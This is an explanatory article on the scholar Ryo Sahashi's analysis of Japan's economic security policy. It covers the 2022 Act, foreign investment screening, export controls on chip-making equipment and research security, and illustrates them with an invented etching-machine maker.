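# Ryo Sahashi on Japan's economic security policy and the protection of technology

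## Who Ryo Sahashi is and why Japan turned to economic security

Ryo Sahashi (佐橋亮, born in 1978) is a professor of international relations at the University of Tokyo who writes about the rivalry between the United States and China and Japan's place in it. That rivalry led him into the debate on economic security, which in Japan means using economic policy to protect the country's safety, including its supplies, infrastructure and technology. Japan's parliament wrote the idea into law in the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 and amended the Act in June 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *On the Deliberation of the Bill to Amend the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026). Much of what Sahashi publishes explains why Tokyo acts as it does, without necessarily endorsing it.

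### His work and his posts

Sahashi studied diplomatic history before turning to economic security. *Ryo Sahashi*, a profile from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Advanced Studies on Asia, lists his doctoral thesis on American policy towards China and Taiwan and his 2015 book on US relations with the "two Chinas" during the Cold War. He taught at Kanagawa University from 2010, moved to the University of Tokyo in 2019 and took up his current professorship in January 2025, according to *Professor Ryo Sahashi*, from the university's Graduate School of Public Policy. He is also a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, according to its profile *Ryo Sahashi*.

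In July 2021 he published *US–China Rivalry: A Shift of American Strategy and Divided Worlds*, a book in Japanese about the change in American strategy towards China. That October he published an essay on the same change, "From Engagement to Competition", in the monthly *Chuo Koron*. Engagement was the older American policy of trading with China and drawing it into international institutions. He had already written about Japan's own choices in a 2020 article in English.

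From January 2021 to December 2023, Sahashi worked at RIETI, the research institute attached to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), on a project about how changes in the international system affect Japan's competitiveness. In March 2023, he and three colleagues published a questionnaire survey there on supply chains and the management of technical know-how. He also holds a visiting post at the research institute of Keidanren, the federation of big Japanese companies.

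The Institute for Advanced Studies on Asia lists Sahashi as a member of two government panels on land: a Cabinet Office council on land use and a Cabinet Secretariat panel on rules for land purchases by foreigners. He also sits on the Foreign Ministry's council on science and technology diplomacy and on a METI panel about strengthening Japan's manufacturing base against geopolitical risk. There is little evidence, however, that he helps to write the policies he describes.

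The land-use council is the best documented of the four. The government created it in June 2022 under a law on land around important facilities and on remote border islands. It has at most ten members, who serve part-time for two-year terms. They advise on which areas the state should watch and what it should recommend to people whose use of land there causes concern, as the Cabinet Secretariat explains in *Council on the Use of Land*. Sahashi is one of the ten full members in the Cabinet Office's *List of Members of the Council on the Use of Land* (2025), which also names six specialist members. In the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 15th Meeting of the Council on the Use of Land* (2026), officials label speakers by role, as "chair" or "secretariat", and blank out an official's name, so outsiders cannot identify Sahashi's remarks or trace their effect on decisions.

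A different panel works most closely on economic security law. It agreed recommendations in January 2026 for amending the 2022 Act. Sahashi is not on the attendance lists in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Summary of the 15th Meeting of the Expert Panel on Economic Security Legislation* (2026) or its *Summary of the 16th Meeting of the Expert Panel on Economic Security Legislation* (2026), which covers the June meeting. Members can miss meetings, so the two lists don't quite prove that he isn't one. Three people from the land-use council's 2025 list attended both meetings: the law professor Rikako Watai and two of the specialist members, Nobukatsu Kanehara and Shigeru Kitamura.

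Sahashi appeared as an expert witness before the lower house's Cabinet Committee when it considered the bill that became the 2022 Act. The invitation is good evidence of his standing, but not evidence that any clause of the law came from him. Similarly, his membership of the panels shows that ministries want his advice, and he presumably learns a good deal about how officials think, but membership alone does not show how much influence he has.

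### A country that depended on both sides

Japan's difficulty before 2022 began with its decision after the Second World War to leave much of its defence to the United States and concentrate on economic growth. Historians call this approach the Yoshida Doctrine, after Shigeru Yoshida, the prime minister who negotiated the peace treaty. Slides from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (2022) give three reasons why Yoshida refused to rearm during those negotiations: the state could hardly afford a single destroyer, the public opposed war, and he feared that the old military would regain its influence.

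Yoshida put economics before security as a temporary measure and expected Japan to rearm eventually. Hayato Ikeda, prime minister from 1960, made that priority lasting. After mass protests that year against the security treaty with Washington, he shelved the questions of revising the treaty and the constitution and promised to double incomes through export-led growth.

China later became Japan's largest trading partner and a source of parts and materials for its factories. Japan therefore relied on the United States for protection while doing much of its business with America's main rival. It could maintain both relationships as long as Washington also favoured engagement with China. China disrupted this arrangement when it used trade to put pressure on Japan, as did the United States when it began to restrict trade and technology on security grounds.

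The first shock came in 2010, when a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japan Coast Guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan arrested the captain. China then restricted exports to Japan of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, electric motors and much electronic equipment. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How Japan is building on U.S. policy for economic security*, Ken Jimbo of Keio University treats the episode as a case of "weaponized interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's term for using trade links to coerce others.

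The Japan Transport and Tourism Research Institute compares this kind of supplier power to a dominant firm's hold over its customers. Each company buys wherever quality, delivery and price are best. Where few alternatives exist, or the price gap is wide, many companies end up with suppliers in the same country. Although each company's choice is sensible, together these choices give that country's government bargaining power.

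In slides that the NLI Research Institute (2022) published, the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki, who edited a book on Biden's America with Sahashi, argues that economic statecraft (the use of trade, investment or aid to reach foreign policy goals) works only against a real vulnerability. Cutting off a common product achieves nothing if the target can buy it elsewhere. A large market also gives leverage, because an exporter that loses access to it needs time and money to find other buyers. Japan was exposed to China both as a buyer of materials and as a seller of goods.

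Chinese leaders have been open about the value of such leverage. Jimbo quotes an April 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called for making international production chains more dependent on China, to deter foreigners from cutting off China's supplies. Xi presented the policy as defensive, but it would still leave Japanese manufacturers that buy from those chains vulnerable to Chinese pressure.

### Washington changes the rules

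The second shock came from Japan's ally, the United States. In its 2017 National Security Strategy, the Trump administration labelled China a revisionist power and declared that "economic security is national security." Two years earlier, China had announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with priority fields such as information technology, AI and new materials. Takashi Shiraishi (2023), in his preface to *Economic Security and Technological Superiority*, reads the plan as a declaration that China meant to lead the world in both industry and military power.

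Congress followed in August 2018 with the defence authorisation act for 2019. Keisuke Iida, in *On the Linkage between Economics and Security*, writes that this act did more than any other event to show people how closely economics and security had become tied. Iida borrows the political scientist Michael Mastanduno's distinction between periods when American governments run economic and security policy separately, each by its own logic, and periods when they run them as one. By 2018 the United States had switched to the second approach, and the other major powers were moving in the same direction.

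According to the Institute of Geoeconomics article, Congress expanded the powers of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies to cover deals involving critical technology, key infrastructure and sensitive personal data. A separate 2018 law tightened export controls, which require companies to get a licence before selling listed goods or technologies abroad, and extended them to 14 groups of emerging technology, including AI and quantum sensing. Federal agencies stopped buying telecommunications and surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera.

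The American export rules affected Japanese companies directly because they still apply to American goods after those goods leave the United States. A company in Osaka that wants to ship an item of American origin to a Chinese buyer on Washington's "entity list" of restricted customers may need a licence from the US Department of Commerce, which usually refuses. Japanese industry complained about this reach. Jimbo, who favours close coordination with Washington, takes the complaint seriously and argues that the United States should negotiate such lists with its allies instead of drawing them up alone.

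Shiraishi points out that Germany, France and Britain also tightened their checks on foreign investment in these years. In 2019 Tokyo set up a preparatory office for an economic team inside its National Security Secretariat, the staff that coordinates security policy for the prime minister. Experts disagree about whether Japan or the United States led. Jimbo says the US government was the first to respond comprehensively and that Japan designed its framework in line with American policy. Suzuki, in the slides, calls economic security an idea that Japan offered to the world first. Both can be partly right, because Japan did not simply copy instruments that came largely from Washington but did more to work them into a single doctrine.

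### The ruling party's proposals of 2020

That doctrine took shape inside Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, whose headquarters for creating a new international order published proposals for an economic security strategy in December 2020. *The Reach of "Economic Security"* (2021), in the magazine *Gaiko*, reports that the government then included the idea in its growth strategy and its main economic policy guidelines for 2021. (A METI slide dates the proposals to February 2020, but *Gaiko* published its account within months of the event.) *Japan's Economic Statecraft* (Amano 2023) likewise traces the concept to the government of Yoshihide Suga, prime minister in 2020 and 2021, and to some five years of scattered discussion before the Act. Fumio Kishida inherited the concept, and his cabinet prepared the bill.

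The party built its strategy on two terms that Japanese policy has used ever since. METI's *Measures against Technology Outflow from the Standpoint of Economic Security* (2025) reproduces their definitions. Strategic autonomy means strengthening the foundations of daily life and the economy so that Japan does not depend too heavily on other countries. For example, a Japanese motor maker that can buy rare earths outside China is much less vulnerable to Chinese pressure.

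Strategic indispensability means expanding the range of fields in which the rest of the world cannot do without Japan. Japanese companies, for example, make most of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings with which chipmakers print circuits. A government that wanted to cut Japan off would first have to consider the risk to its own chip factories. In a brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Suzuki describes autonomy and indispensability as complementary, since autonomy keeps Japan from giving in to coercion and indispensability makes others less inclined to try it.

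The wider term has been harder to define. In Japan "economic security" used to mean a stable economy and stocks of raw materials, and *Gaiko* found in 2021 that official documents still described it inconsistently. The Foreign Ministry's *What Is Economic Security?* now uses the definition in the 2022 National Security Strategy, which is securing national interests such as peace, safety and prosperity by economic measures. A simple Japanese example is a reserve of rare metals, which costs money every year but is useful when a supplier stops selling. The definition may change, since the government was revising the strategy when the National Security Secretariat presented the Cabinet Secretariat's *The Future Direction of "Economic Security" in National Security* (2026) in August.

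Suzuki notes a difference from American usage that matters for Japan's later policy. Japanese discussions usually assume a deliberate adversary who halts exports or plants malicious software in a power grid. Americans who talk about resilient supply chains also have earthquakes and pandemics in mind, and in the United States the phrase can suggest protectionism.

### Dual-use technology and decoupling

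Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Carbon fibre, a Japanese speciality, goes into golf clubs and airliners as well as missiles. METI officials say that armed forces once paid for the most advanced research, which later led to civilian products, but that private companies now lead in many fields and foreign militaries look for ways to acquire their technology. Carbon fibre and photoresists are both on a METI list of 15 technologies that companies must report to the ministry before transferring them abroad.

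During the Cold War, the Western allies dealt with this problem by keeping strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, with which they traded little anyway. China's economy, by contrast, is closely linked to theirs. Decoupling, the separation of linked economies or technology systems, would force a Japanese carmaker, for instance, to remove Chinese parts from the cars it sells in America and run a second supply chain for those it sells in China. In 2023 the Nakasone Peace Institute, a Tokyo think tank, called complete decoupling unrealistic. It argued that making every important good at home would make Japan less efficient and poorer, leaving it with less to spend on its own security.

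METI officials similarly tell companies that staying at home and avoiding foreign partners will not keep them safe, and that they should keep expanding abroad once they have protected their core technology. The slides also include a 2024 speech by Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who said that Washington wanted "de-risking", with strict controls on a few sensitive technologies, rather than decoupling. Nobody in this debate has found an easy way to decide how few. Suzuki advises keeping the list of protected goods and technologies as short as possible and leaving the rest to free trade, but concedes that free trade and economic security will inevitably conflict.

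## His position in 2020 and 2021: keep the alliance and keep China in the regional economy

The conflict between free trade and economic security was already plain in November 2020, when a Peking University journal published *Japan's strategy amid US–China confrontation* (Sahashi, 2020). In it, Sahashi argued that Japan's main goal is a stable region whose economies depend on one another, and that the alliance with the United States is a means to that goal. The university also published an authorised Chinese translation.

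A sceptic might wonder whether he softened the argument for readers in Beijing. But in May Sahashi (2020), in *Japan’s Search for Order and Stability*, had made much the same case in the magazine of an Estonian defence institute. (The version on the institute's main website, ICDS's *Japan’s Search for Order and Stability* (2020), has no byline, but the magazine's conference edition names him as the author.)

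### The alliance as a tool

Sahashi asks why Japan under Shinzo Abe, prime minister from 2012 to 2020, strengthened its defences while cooperating economically with China. Abe's government raised the defence budget, bought American equipment and reinterpreted the constitution so that Japanese forces could help to defend allies. Many scholars concluded that Japan was building up its strength against China, but a country set only on containing China had little reason to follow Abe's economic policy. His government was negotiating a regional trade pact that included China, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, and did not rule out Chinese entry to the Trans-Pacific Partnership. It also worked with Beijing on infrastructure in third countries. It stayed out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China had founded, but largely accepted the bank's work.

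Sahashi explains this position through Japan's circumstances. Japan is next to China, its manufacturers supply high-technology parts to factories across Asia, and its economy has struggled to grow. It therefore needs a peaceful region that is open to trade. Its tools are international rules, diplomacy with China and the American alliance. He calls the alliance the cornerstone of Japanese diplomacy, but adds that "the preservation of the relationship itself is not an objective."

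A rift between Washington and Beijing is therefore bad for Japan, even if it makes the United States a more attentive ally. For decades the two powers were on tolerable terms, China put up with American alliances in Asia, and both joined more international institutions. Sahashi doubts that Japan can restore those conditions, because its influence on the confrontation is "peripheral".

Sahashi does not advocate neutrality between the United States and China. He denies that Japan wants to stand at an equal distance from them, and says it fears an Asia without American leadership. Six years later, in *The Two Logics Driving Japan's Security Policy*, Sahashi (2026) still described keeping the United States engaged in the region as an aim of Japanese policy.

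### Evidence from 1972 to 2018

His first piece of evidence is Japan's opening of diplomatic relations with China in 1972. The Japanese government had learned of the US approach to China only just before Richard Nixon announced it in July 1971. Despite the shock, the new prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, saw an opportunity. He met Nixon in Honolulu to secure his approval and then went to China. The Chinese government did not ask Japan to revisit its defence treaty with the United States, so Japan gained a relationship with China and kept the alliance.

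Japan then paid for large projects in China and sent money, technology and training, because it believed a developed and stable neighbour was in its own interest. It also used the aid as leverage, suspending some of it to protest a Chinese nuclear test and Chinese activity in waters where Japan has economic rights. In the 1990s, when European governments were more critical of China's human rights record, Japan was the first member of the G7 to restore normal relations. It considered inviting China to observe the 2000 summit in Okinawa, though Beijing was wary.

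The 1972 case is weaker evidence for Sahashi's position than it looks. Nixon had already moved to improve relations with China before Tanaka did, so the case doesn't show what Japan does when Washington turns against China. Abe's conduct is better evidence. In 2017 he sent the second-ranking politician in his party to a meeting on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad. In October 2018, as relations between Washington and Beijing worsened, he went to Beijing himself and spoke of moving from confrontation to cooperation.

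Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi's visits to the Yasukuni Shrine in the early 2000s are also awkward for Sahashi's account. Many Chinese associate the shrine with Japan's wartime aggression, and the visits badly damaged relations with China. Sahashi says they were inconsistent with Japan's grand strategy. He may well be right, but if every departure from the strategy counts as a lapse, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim that Japan had such a strategy. He does concede that by then public opinion in both countries had made it impossible to run the relationship on strategic grounds alone.

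### Was Japan balancing against China?

In international relations, balancing means building up arms and alliances against a rising power, while hedging means keeping options open with more than one side. Sahashi rejects hedging as a description of Japan. He thinks balancing is partly accurate, but that scholars have overemphasized it.

Sahashi grants that for a time Abe's government was warier of China than Washington was, that it deepened security ties with Southeast Asia and Europe, and that it urged the Americans to plan their Asia policy with China in mind. He also grants that Japan increasingly saw China more as a security problem than as an economic partner. But he argues that Abe wanted to check China without excluding it, and that Abe kept trying to settle Japan's disputes with China.

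The Free and Open Indo-Pacific was Abe's programme for regional order. Satake and Sahashi (2020), in *The Rise of China and Japan’s ‘Vision’ for Free and Open Indo-Pacific*, read it as an attempt to bring every country in the region, including China, into a common framework, though many observers saw it as disguised containment. They admit that Japan is short of resources, faces legal constraints and cannot count on regional consensus. Unless Japan deals with these problems, they write, the vision could turn out to be "a mere utopian dream".

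Some of the best evidence against Sahashi's view comes from a Japanese official who, signing as "Y.A.", published "The Virtues of a Confrontational China Strategy" in *The American Interest* in April 2020. In his May essay, Sahashi accepts that the piece reflects real frustration in Tokyo with Barack Obama's China policy, but denies that Japan values confrontation as much as Y.A. does. He infers Japan's strategy mainly from its conduct, since officials work in separate departments and do not always think in terms of stability. That method is reasonable, but Y.A. had apparently thought about the strategy as a whole and come to a different view.

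Other researchers have found that Japan sides firmly with the United States. Liff (2019), in *Unambivalent alignment*, examined security policy, trade and investment, and public opinion since 2009, and called it a fallacy that Japan hedges. Sahashi cites him with approval. More recently, Pacheco Pardo, Jo and colleagues, in *Beyond Hedging?*, found that Japan has consistently aligned with the United States since 2013. They contrast Japan with South Korea, which moved from hedging to balancing against China.

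These findings do not show whether Japan aligns with the United States to hold China down or to keep the region steady, since a bigger defence budget fits either motive. Cases in which the two aims conflict are more useful evidence. Sahashi mentions one, the fight over 5G mobile networks, in which Japan backed the American position in public and kept quiet about its worries over Washington's approach. A government that cared most about balancing against China would have done much the same. Sahashi argues persuasively that balancing does not explain a good deal of Japan's economic diplomacy, but his case that Japan puts stability first when Washington insists on a choice is much weaker.

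The Asan Forum's *Accommodation versus Alliance*, from the same period, makes the related complaint that Japan had yet to explain how it would combine pragmatism towards China with closeness to the United States.

### How far to follow Washington on technology

In the second half of the November article, Sahashi gives a forecast that partly explains this. He expects the confrontation to last at least a decade, and Japan and the United States to work more closely on science, technology and economic security. Because Japan worries about the military use of advanced technology and about research results leaking from its laboratories, he expects it to adopt systems like those of other advanced economies. He names secret patents, which keep sensitive inventions out of public records, security clearances for people who handle secrets, and stronger rules on research integrity. He also expects Tokyo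 to seek multilateral arrangements on economic security. He was right about secret patents, which parliament included in the 2022 Act.

Sahashi sees several reasons why Japan would not fully follow the American line. Many Japanese companies make parts for supply chains that also include Chinese firms, and they were reluctant to give up the Chinese market, which was growing again after the first months of Covid-19. Most Asian countries outside the American alliances do not want to take sides, so strengthening the alliance network alone could divide the region. The United States was also asking its allies to carry more of the burden, and Sahashi was unsure whether it would keep its security commitments or put free trade ahead of protectionism.

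Sahashi thinks Japan can act with some independence in making international rules. His examples are "data free flow with trust", a Japanese proposal for moving data across borders under shared safeguards, and the trade pact that the remaining members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership created after the United States withdrew. He thinks Japan might sometimes join other countries in positions that differ from both Washington's and Beijing's, though he does not think this would stop the confrontation between the two.

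On decoupling, Sahashi predicts that Tokyo will watch what other developed countries do and look for ways to regulate on grounds of economic security, while continuing "strategically non-sensitive" trade and investment with China. A Japanese company might, for example, still be free to sell a Chinese manufacturer ordinary car parts but not advanced chipmaking tools. However, Sahashi does not say what makes a product sensitive. If Washington keeps adding to its list of sensitive products and Japan feels obliged to follow, the trade he expects to survive will shrink.

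Yongtao Gui of Peking University describes the same compromise with a different emphasis. He says Japan imitates and follows the United States in economic statecraft, but also protects its own "strategically indispensable" industries and tries to prevent technology leaks without losing its exports to China.

### What Biden kept and what he changed

Japan's freedom to act therefore depended heavily on American policy, the subject of Sahashi's 2021 book. In slides from August 2020, *US–China Conflict: A Major Turning Point*, he judged that forty years of scientific cooperation between the two powers were ending. He predicted that a new president would remain tough on China but would not simply continue Donald Trump's policy.

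In spring 2022 he reviewed Joe Biden's first year in a chapter called *US–China Economic Conflict and the Biden Administration*, and the prediction had proved largely correct. Biden kept the tariffs on Chinese goods and extended the export and investment controls he had inherited. But Trump had wanted a trade deal that he could show to voters, whereas Biden had no such motive and did not make a wholesale attack on Communist Party rule. Biden also relied more on allies, put more weight on industrial policy, and promised a "foreign policy for the middle class", so he had to justify measures against China at home as well. Sahashi concludes that the goals and instruments of economic policy towards China changed much less than the tone.

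Washington mainly feared that China would catch up with the United States in advanced technology and then overtake it. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which shares technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, made this a military problem too. In April 2021 the Commerce Department put seven Chinese supercomputing companies and organisations on its list of restricted customers, and in November it added eight quantum computing companies. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said openly that the United States should work with allies to slow Chinese innovation. In slides from about spring 2021, *US–China Conflict and Economic Security under the Biden Administration*, Sahashi adds that Americans also worried that China could use its combined economic, diplomatic, military and technological power to force changes on other countries and on the international order.

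Semiconductors also worried Washington because American companies had outsourced much of their manufacturing to East Asia, near two possible wars, in the Taiwan Strait and on the Korean Peninsula. Congress was considering $52 billion in support for domestic chipmaking. Sahashi notes an estimate that full self-sufficiency would cost about $1 trillion, and does not expect the government to spend close to that much. The United States would still need foreign suppliers, which gave allies such as Japan a part in the policy.

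In April 2021 Biden and Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga agreed on a partnership on competitiveness and resilience, and Sahashi suggests that economic security, in a broad sense, was becoming another pillar of the alliance. But the US Commerce Department also asked foreign chipmakers, including Japan's Renesas, for information about their supply chains, which alarmed companies with trade secrets to protect. Sahashi observes that many American measures taken in the name of security seemed to favour American business, which could make it harder to win allies' support.

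Sahashi doubts that talks between Washington and Beijing could help much. The two governments met often in 2021, and the Americans wanted to prevent a collision and cooperate on global problems such as climate change, but they were not offering to compete less. He thinks that from Washington's point of view the economic conflict could end only when China's growth slowed decisively.

Sahashi expected the two economies to separate slowly and only partially, because they were so closely linked, though a major security crisis could speed this up. Trade and investment in less sensitive technology were growing, which gives some support to his earlier view that Japan could protect a limited range of technology and keep the rest of its business with China. But that range was widening. Washington was also restricting Chinese companies over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and Sahashi suspects that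 it did so partly to keep important technology out of China's hands.

### What he advised Japan to do

Almost all of this is description or forecast. When Sahashi writes about secret patents, security clearances or non-sensitive trade in the 2020 article, he is saying what Japan will do, not recommending it. His advice there is about diplomacy. Japan and China should first deal with their bilateral problems and improve the political mood, and practical cooperation should follow progress between their leaders. He also thinks the Japanese public needs to see that relations with China are useful. In the May essay, he says that a promise from China's leader to halt Chinese maritime activity would help to reassure the region.

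He gave more direct advice on technology in a July 2020 memo with three colleagues, *Synchronizing the American and Japanese Debates on China* (Cooper, Lind and colleagues, 2020). They support joint regulation of researchers with links to China's military and intelligence services, but see no need to cut off all scientific exchange. They want many countries to act together, since China could otherwise turn to those that stayed out, as the Soviet Union did with Finland during the Cold War. They also warn that Japan would suffer if American sanctions caused a regional slowdown or a wholesale restructuring of supply chains. These are joint views, and there is no way to tell who contributed which.

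Writing alone, Sahashi was more direct in *The Basic Policy of Biden's Diplomacy and China*, an April 2021 article for Keidanren's monthly magazine. He told its business readers not to expect looser controls on exports and investment. He wrote that Japan should do more on economic security and human rights, but also recognise that Washington would ask more and more of its allies. He wanted Tokyo to take the lead with measures that followed international rules and norms, rather than just react to American requests. He did not say which technologies Japan should protect or which foreign investments it should refuse.

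## The 2022 Act, investment screening and the protection of technology

Japan's economic security policy rests partly on the Economic Security Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2022, and partly on other laws. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act governs who may buy into a sensitive Japanese company and what that company may sell abroad. A 2024 law governs who may see certain government secrets. Sahashi led university research on economic security, but his own writing about technology controls deals mostly with American ones.

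Kisaragi, a company invented to illustrate the rules, makes etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon wafers. Its shares trade in Tokyo, it works with a university laboratory, and a good part of its sales go to China.

### Subsidies, secret patents and clearances

The Act has four parts. One helps companies secure supplies of important goods, including semiconductors, batteries and permanent magnets. Kisaragi could submit a plan to find a second supplier for a scarce component, and the government could pay part of the cost. Nagino and Glosserman (2025) report in *Japan Sets the Pace for Private Sector Economic Security Management* that officials had approved 85 such plans by June 2024, with subsidies of about $6 billion. Since March 2024 the subsidies have come with conditions. If Kisaragi has a technology in which Japan leads, it must limit access to that technology, keep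 track of the employees who know it, check its business partners and control any transfer.

The infrastructure part applies to more than 200 companies in 15 sectors, such as energy, logistics and finance. Before they install important systems, they must submit a plan that gives details of suppliers down to the end of the chain. The responsible minister can recommend changes and, if the company refuses, order them. Nagino and Glosserman add that some regulators have asked companies to drop Chinese and Russian suppliers. These rules would affect Kisaragi only if it sold something to an infrastructure company.

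The Act also supports research on advanced technology, mainly through a fund called the K Program, which began with 250 billion yen for fields such as space, quantum technology and AI. For each project, officials and researchers sit on a joint council. The officials explain what the state needs, and the researchers accept the same duty of confidentiality as civil servants.

The remaining part is the system of secret patents, which has operated since May 2024 and covers 25 fields. Suppose Kisaragi's engineers discover that a film they developed for their machines also absorbs radar. A patent application would normally make public how to make the film. But aircraft stealth is one of the 25 fields, so the government can keep the invention secret and stop Kisaragi from using it commercially, in return for compensation. An ordinary improvement to an etching machine would probably not qualify.

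Sahashi forecast in 2020 that Japan would adopt security clearances too. The 2022 Act left them out, but parliament created them in a separate law in May 2024. The government investigates the people who will handle secret information, then shares it with approved companies under contract. Secrets from an ally go to the Japanese government before they reach a company like Kisaragi.

### A foreign investor

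A foreign fund now wants to buy 3 per cent of Kisaragi. Because chip-making equipment is a designated sector, the foreign exchange law requires the fund to notify the government before it buys 1 per cent or more. A 2019 amendment lowered the threshold from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Hiroki Harada, a professor of administrative law at Kyoto University, explains in *Economic Security from the Perspective of Administrative Law* (2025) that a shareholder with 1 per cent can put proposals to the shareholders' meeting. Many investors can skip the notification if they accept conditions, such as staying off the board and away from secret technology.

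Notification differs slightly from a licence because the fund is free to buy unless the government objects within a set period, and officials must justify stopping the deal. They have formally stopped only one, in 2008, when the British fund TCI tried to buy more shares in the electricity company J-Power.

That single case is weak evidence of how strict the screening is. According to Harada, officials ask investors to write pledges into their notifications and would treat a broken pledge as a false notification, which can lead to criminal penalties. In practice this is close to a licensing system, and he doubts that the law gives officials a clear basis for it. He suggests a law that would let the government sign binding agreements with investors. His complaint seems fair, because investors cannot easily know in advance what they will have to promise, and outsiders cannot count the deals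 that investors changed or dropped after talking to officials.

### A Chinese customer

A Chinese chipmaker orders ten of Kisaragi's machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then sought similar limits from Japan and the Netherlands. In July 2023 Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its export control list. The rules do not single out China, but procedures are simpler for sales to friendly countries. Kisaragi needs METI's approval for each sale of a listed machine to China.

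Even if an older machine is not on the list, Kisaragi must apply for a licence if it knows that the buyer might use the machine to develop weapons of mass destruction, or if METI notifies it that it must apply.

Armstrong (2024) reports in *Economic Security in Japan* that Japanese companies had about 32 per cent of the world market for chip-making equipment in 2022, and that China was their biggest export market.

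If Kisaragi explains a controlled process to a visiting Chinese engineer in Osaka, the law also treats that conversation as an export. Since 2022, the same has applied to conversations with some long-term residents, such as those who work under a foreign government's direction or depend on its money.

Even so, the Japan Economic Foundation has published a warning that the foreign exchange law does not cover some of the essential know-how behind Japan's chip-making equipment and materials. METI's newer requirement that companies report certain transfers in advance should close part of that gap.

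### A university project

Finally, Kisaragi and its university partner win public money to develop AI that controls the etching process. A Chinese researcher wants to join the project. Under a 2021 government policy, researchers and their institutions should disclose foreign posts and funding, but they decide for themselves how to check for risks.

In June 2024, *Recommendations on Measures to Prevent Technology Outflow*, from the government's expert panel on economic security law, proposed going further. The panel said that all programmes awarding research money by competition should apply the existing policy properly. In high-risk fields, they should also match other advanced countries' checks when a foreign partner asks for them or Japan needs them to take part as an equal. For example, a university might search published papers to see where an applicant has worked. The panel wanted ministries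 to choose the programmes and settle the details, so Kisaragi's laboratory did not yet face a uniform rule.

The same panel also warned against discrimination by nationality and against rules so burdensome that good researchers would stay away. For instance, it advised companies not to try to control what a scientist remembers after leaving a project.

Japan and the United States both exempt basic research from export controls, but Japan's exemption does not cover applied work, such as a joint project with industry. An American university can often use the exemption for applied work too, if it intends to publish the results. Kisaragi's partner might therefore need a licence to share controlled technology with the Chinese researcher when an American laboratory doing much the same work would not. Keisuke Nakao of the University of Tokyo described this difference at a symposium in September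 2022, according to a summary published by the university's Institute for Future Initiatives (2022).

### Sahashi on research, chips and AI

In his closing remarks at that symposium, Sahashi said, according to the summary, that harmonising the two countries' legal systems was a big challenge and that the discussion should continue. He does not seem to have proposed a solution, and a METI official on the last panel had none either.

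Sahashi treats these subjects most fully in his 2022 chapter on the Biden administration. He explains that the United States traditionally did its science in the open, even in the defence industry, until Americans began to see openness as a weakness. The Trump administration concentrated on stopping leaks. After Biden's turn to industrial policy, American and Chinese policy came to look as if each country had learned from the other.

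He then asks how efficient research can be without Chinese partners, but leaves the question open. It matters to Kisaragi's university laboratory, which could lose a talented colleague without learning whether that person was a risk. Sahashi reports that the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that investigated scientists with Chinese backgrounds, often struggled to bring cases over leaks themselves. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sahashi mentions this as evidence that Americans disagreed about how hard to press China, not as a lesson for Japan.

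Sahashi asks whether rich countries that have lost their chip factories can bring production back. He notes that Japan and the European Union were subsidising chipmaking, as the United States was, but does not judge whether Japan should. His comments on AI are also descriptive. He notes that a commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended in 2021 that the American government lead the competition in AI, much as China's government does. He adds that Washington kept putting Chinese AI companies on its lists of restricted firms.

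Sahashi was more willing to warn about retaliation. He told readers of his early 2022 notes, *US–China Relations and the Taiwan Strait*, to watch for tighter American controls on capital and imports that year, and for China's response. The chapter describes a possible vicious circle in which American pressure leads China to punish foreign companies. Kisaragi could then lose Chinese customers even for machines it is still free to sell.

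Sahashi's slides from spring 2021 quote James Mulvenon, an American specialist on China's technology policy, in place of an outlook. Mulvenon argued that export controls are not always the best tool and that sanctions, investment reviews or research spending sometimes work better. Sahashi evidently thought the argument worth showing to an audience of export-control specialists, but he did not say that he agreed.

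There is no readily available statement by Sahashi on the 1 per cent threshold, the 2023 export controls or the 2024 proposals for research funding. He presumably gave his view of the Act itself when he testified in parliament.

### Is Japan backing the right technologies?

Before the Act passed, Kazuto Suzuki (2022) argued in *Toward a New Tech Policy for the Age of Economic Security* that restrictions on foreign students and researchers would probably harm science, which benefits from varied input and a free flow of ideas. He also thought the government confused good technology with competitive products. American and Japanese companies can make 5G equipment, for example, but it costs considerably more than China's. In his view, if Japan wants to depend less on China, its companies need products that people will buy.

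A year after the Act passed, he made a related criticism in the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *How Will the Economic Security Law Change Japan's Sci-Tech Policy?* (2023). The Act was supposed to make Japan indispensable, but the government's choice of 20 broad fields and its plan for a think tank to study technology in other countries suggested to him that it was still trying to catch up where Japan lagged instead of building on its strengths. The one real change he saw was that the Act, by funding dual-use research through the Cabinet Office, might draw in Japanese academics, who had long avoided money from the defence ministry.

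The subsidies for chip factories fit his description. Armstrong puts government support for the chip industry at 3.9 trillion yen over the three years to April 2024, or 0.71 per cent of Japan's GDP. Of this, 1.2 trillion yen went to a plant in Kumamoto for the Taiwanese company TSMC, and 920 billion yen to Rapidus, a new Japanese company that hopes to make the most advanced chips. Both projects are meant to recover ground that Japan has lost. In Kisaragi's industry, by contrast, Japan is already hard to replace. The government's 2024 conditions on supply-chain subsidies are meant to protect such strengths, but they do not necessarily extend Japan's lead.

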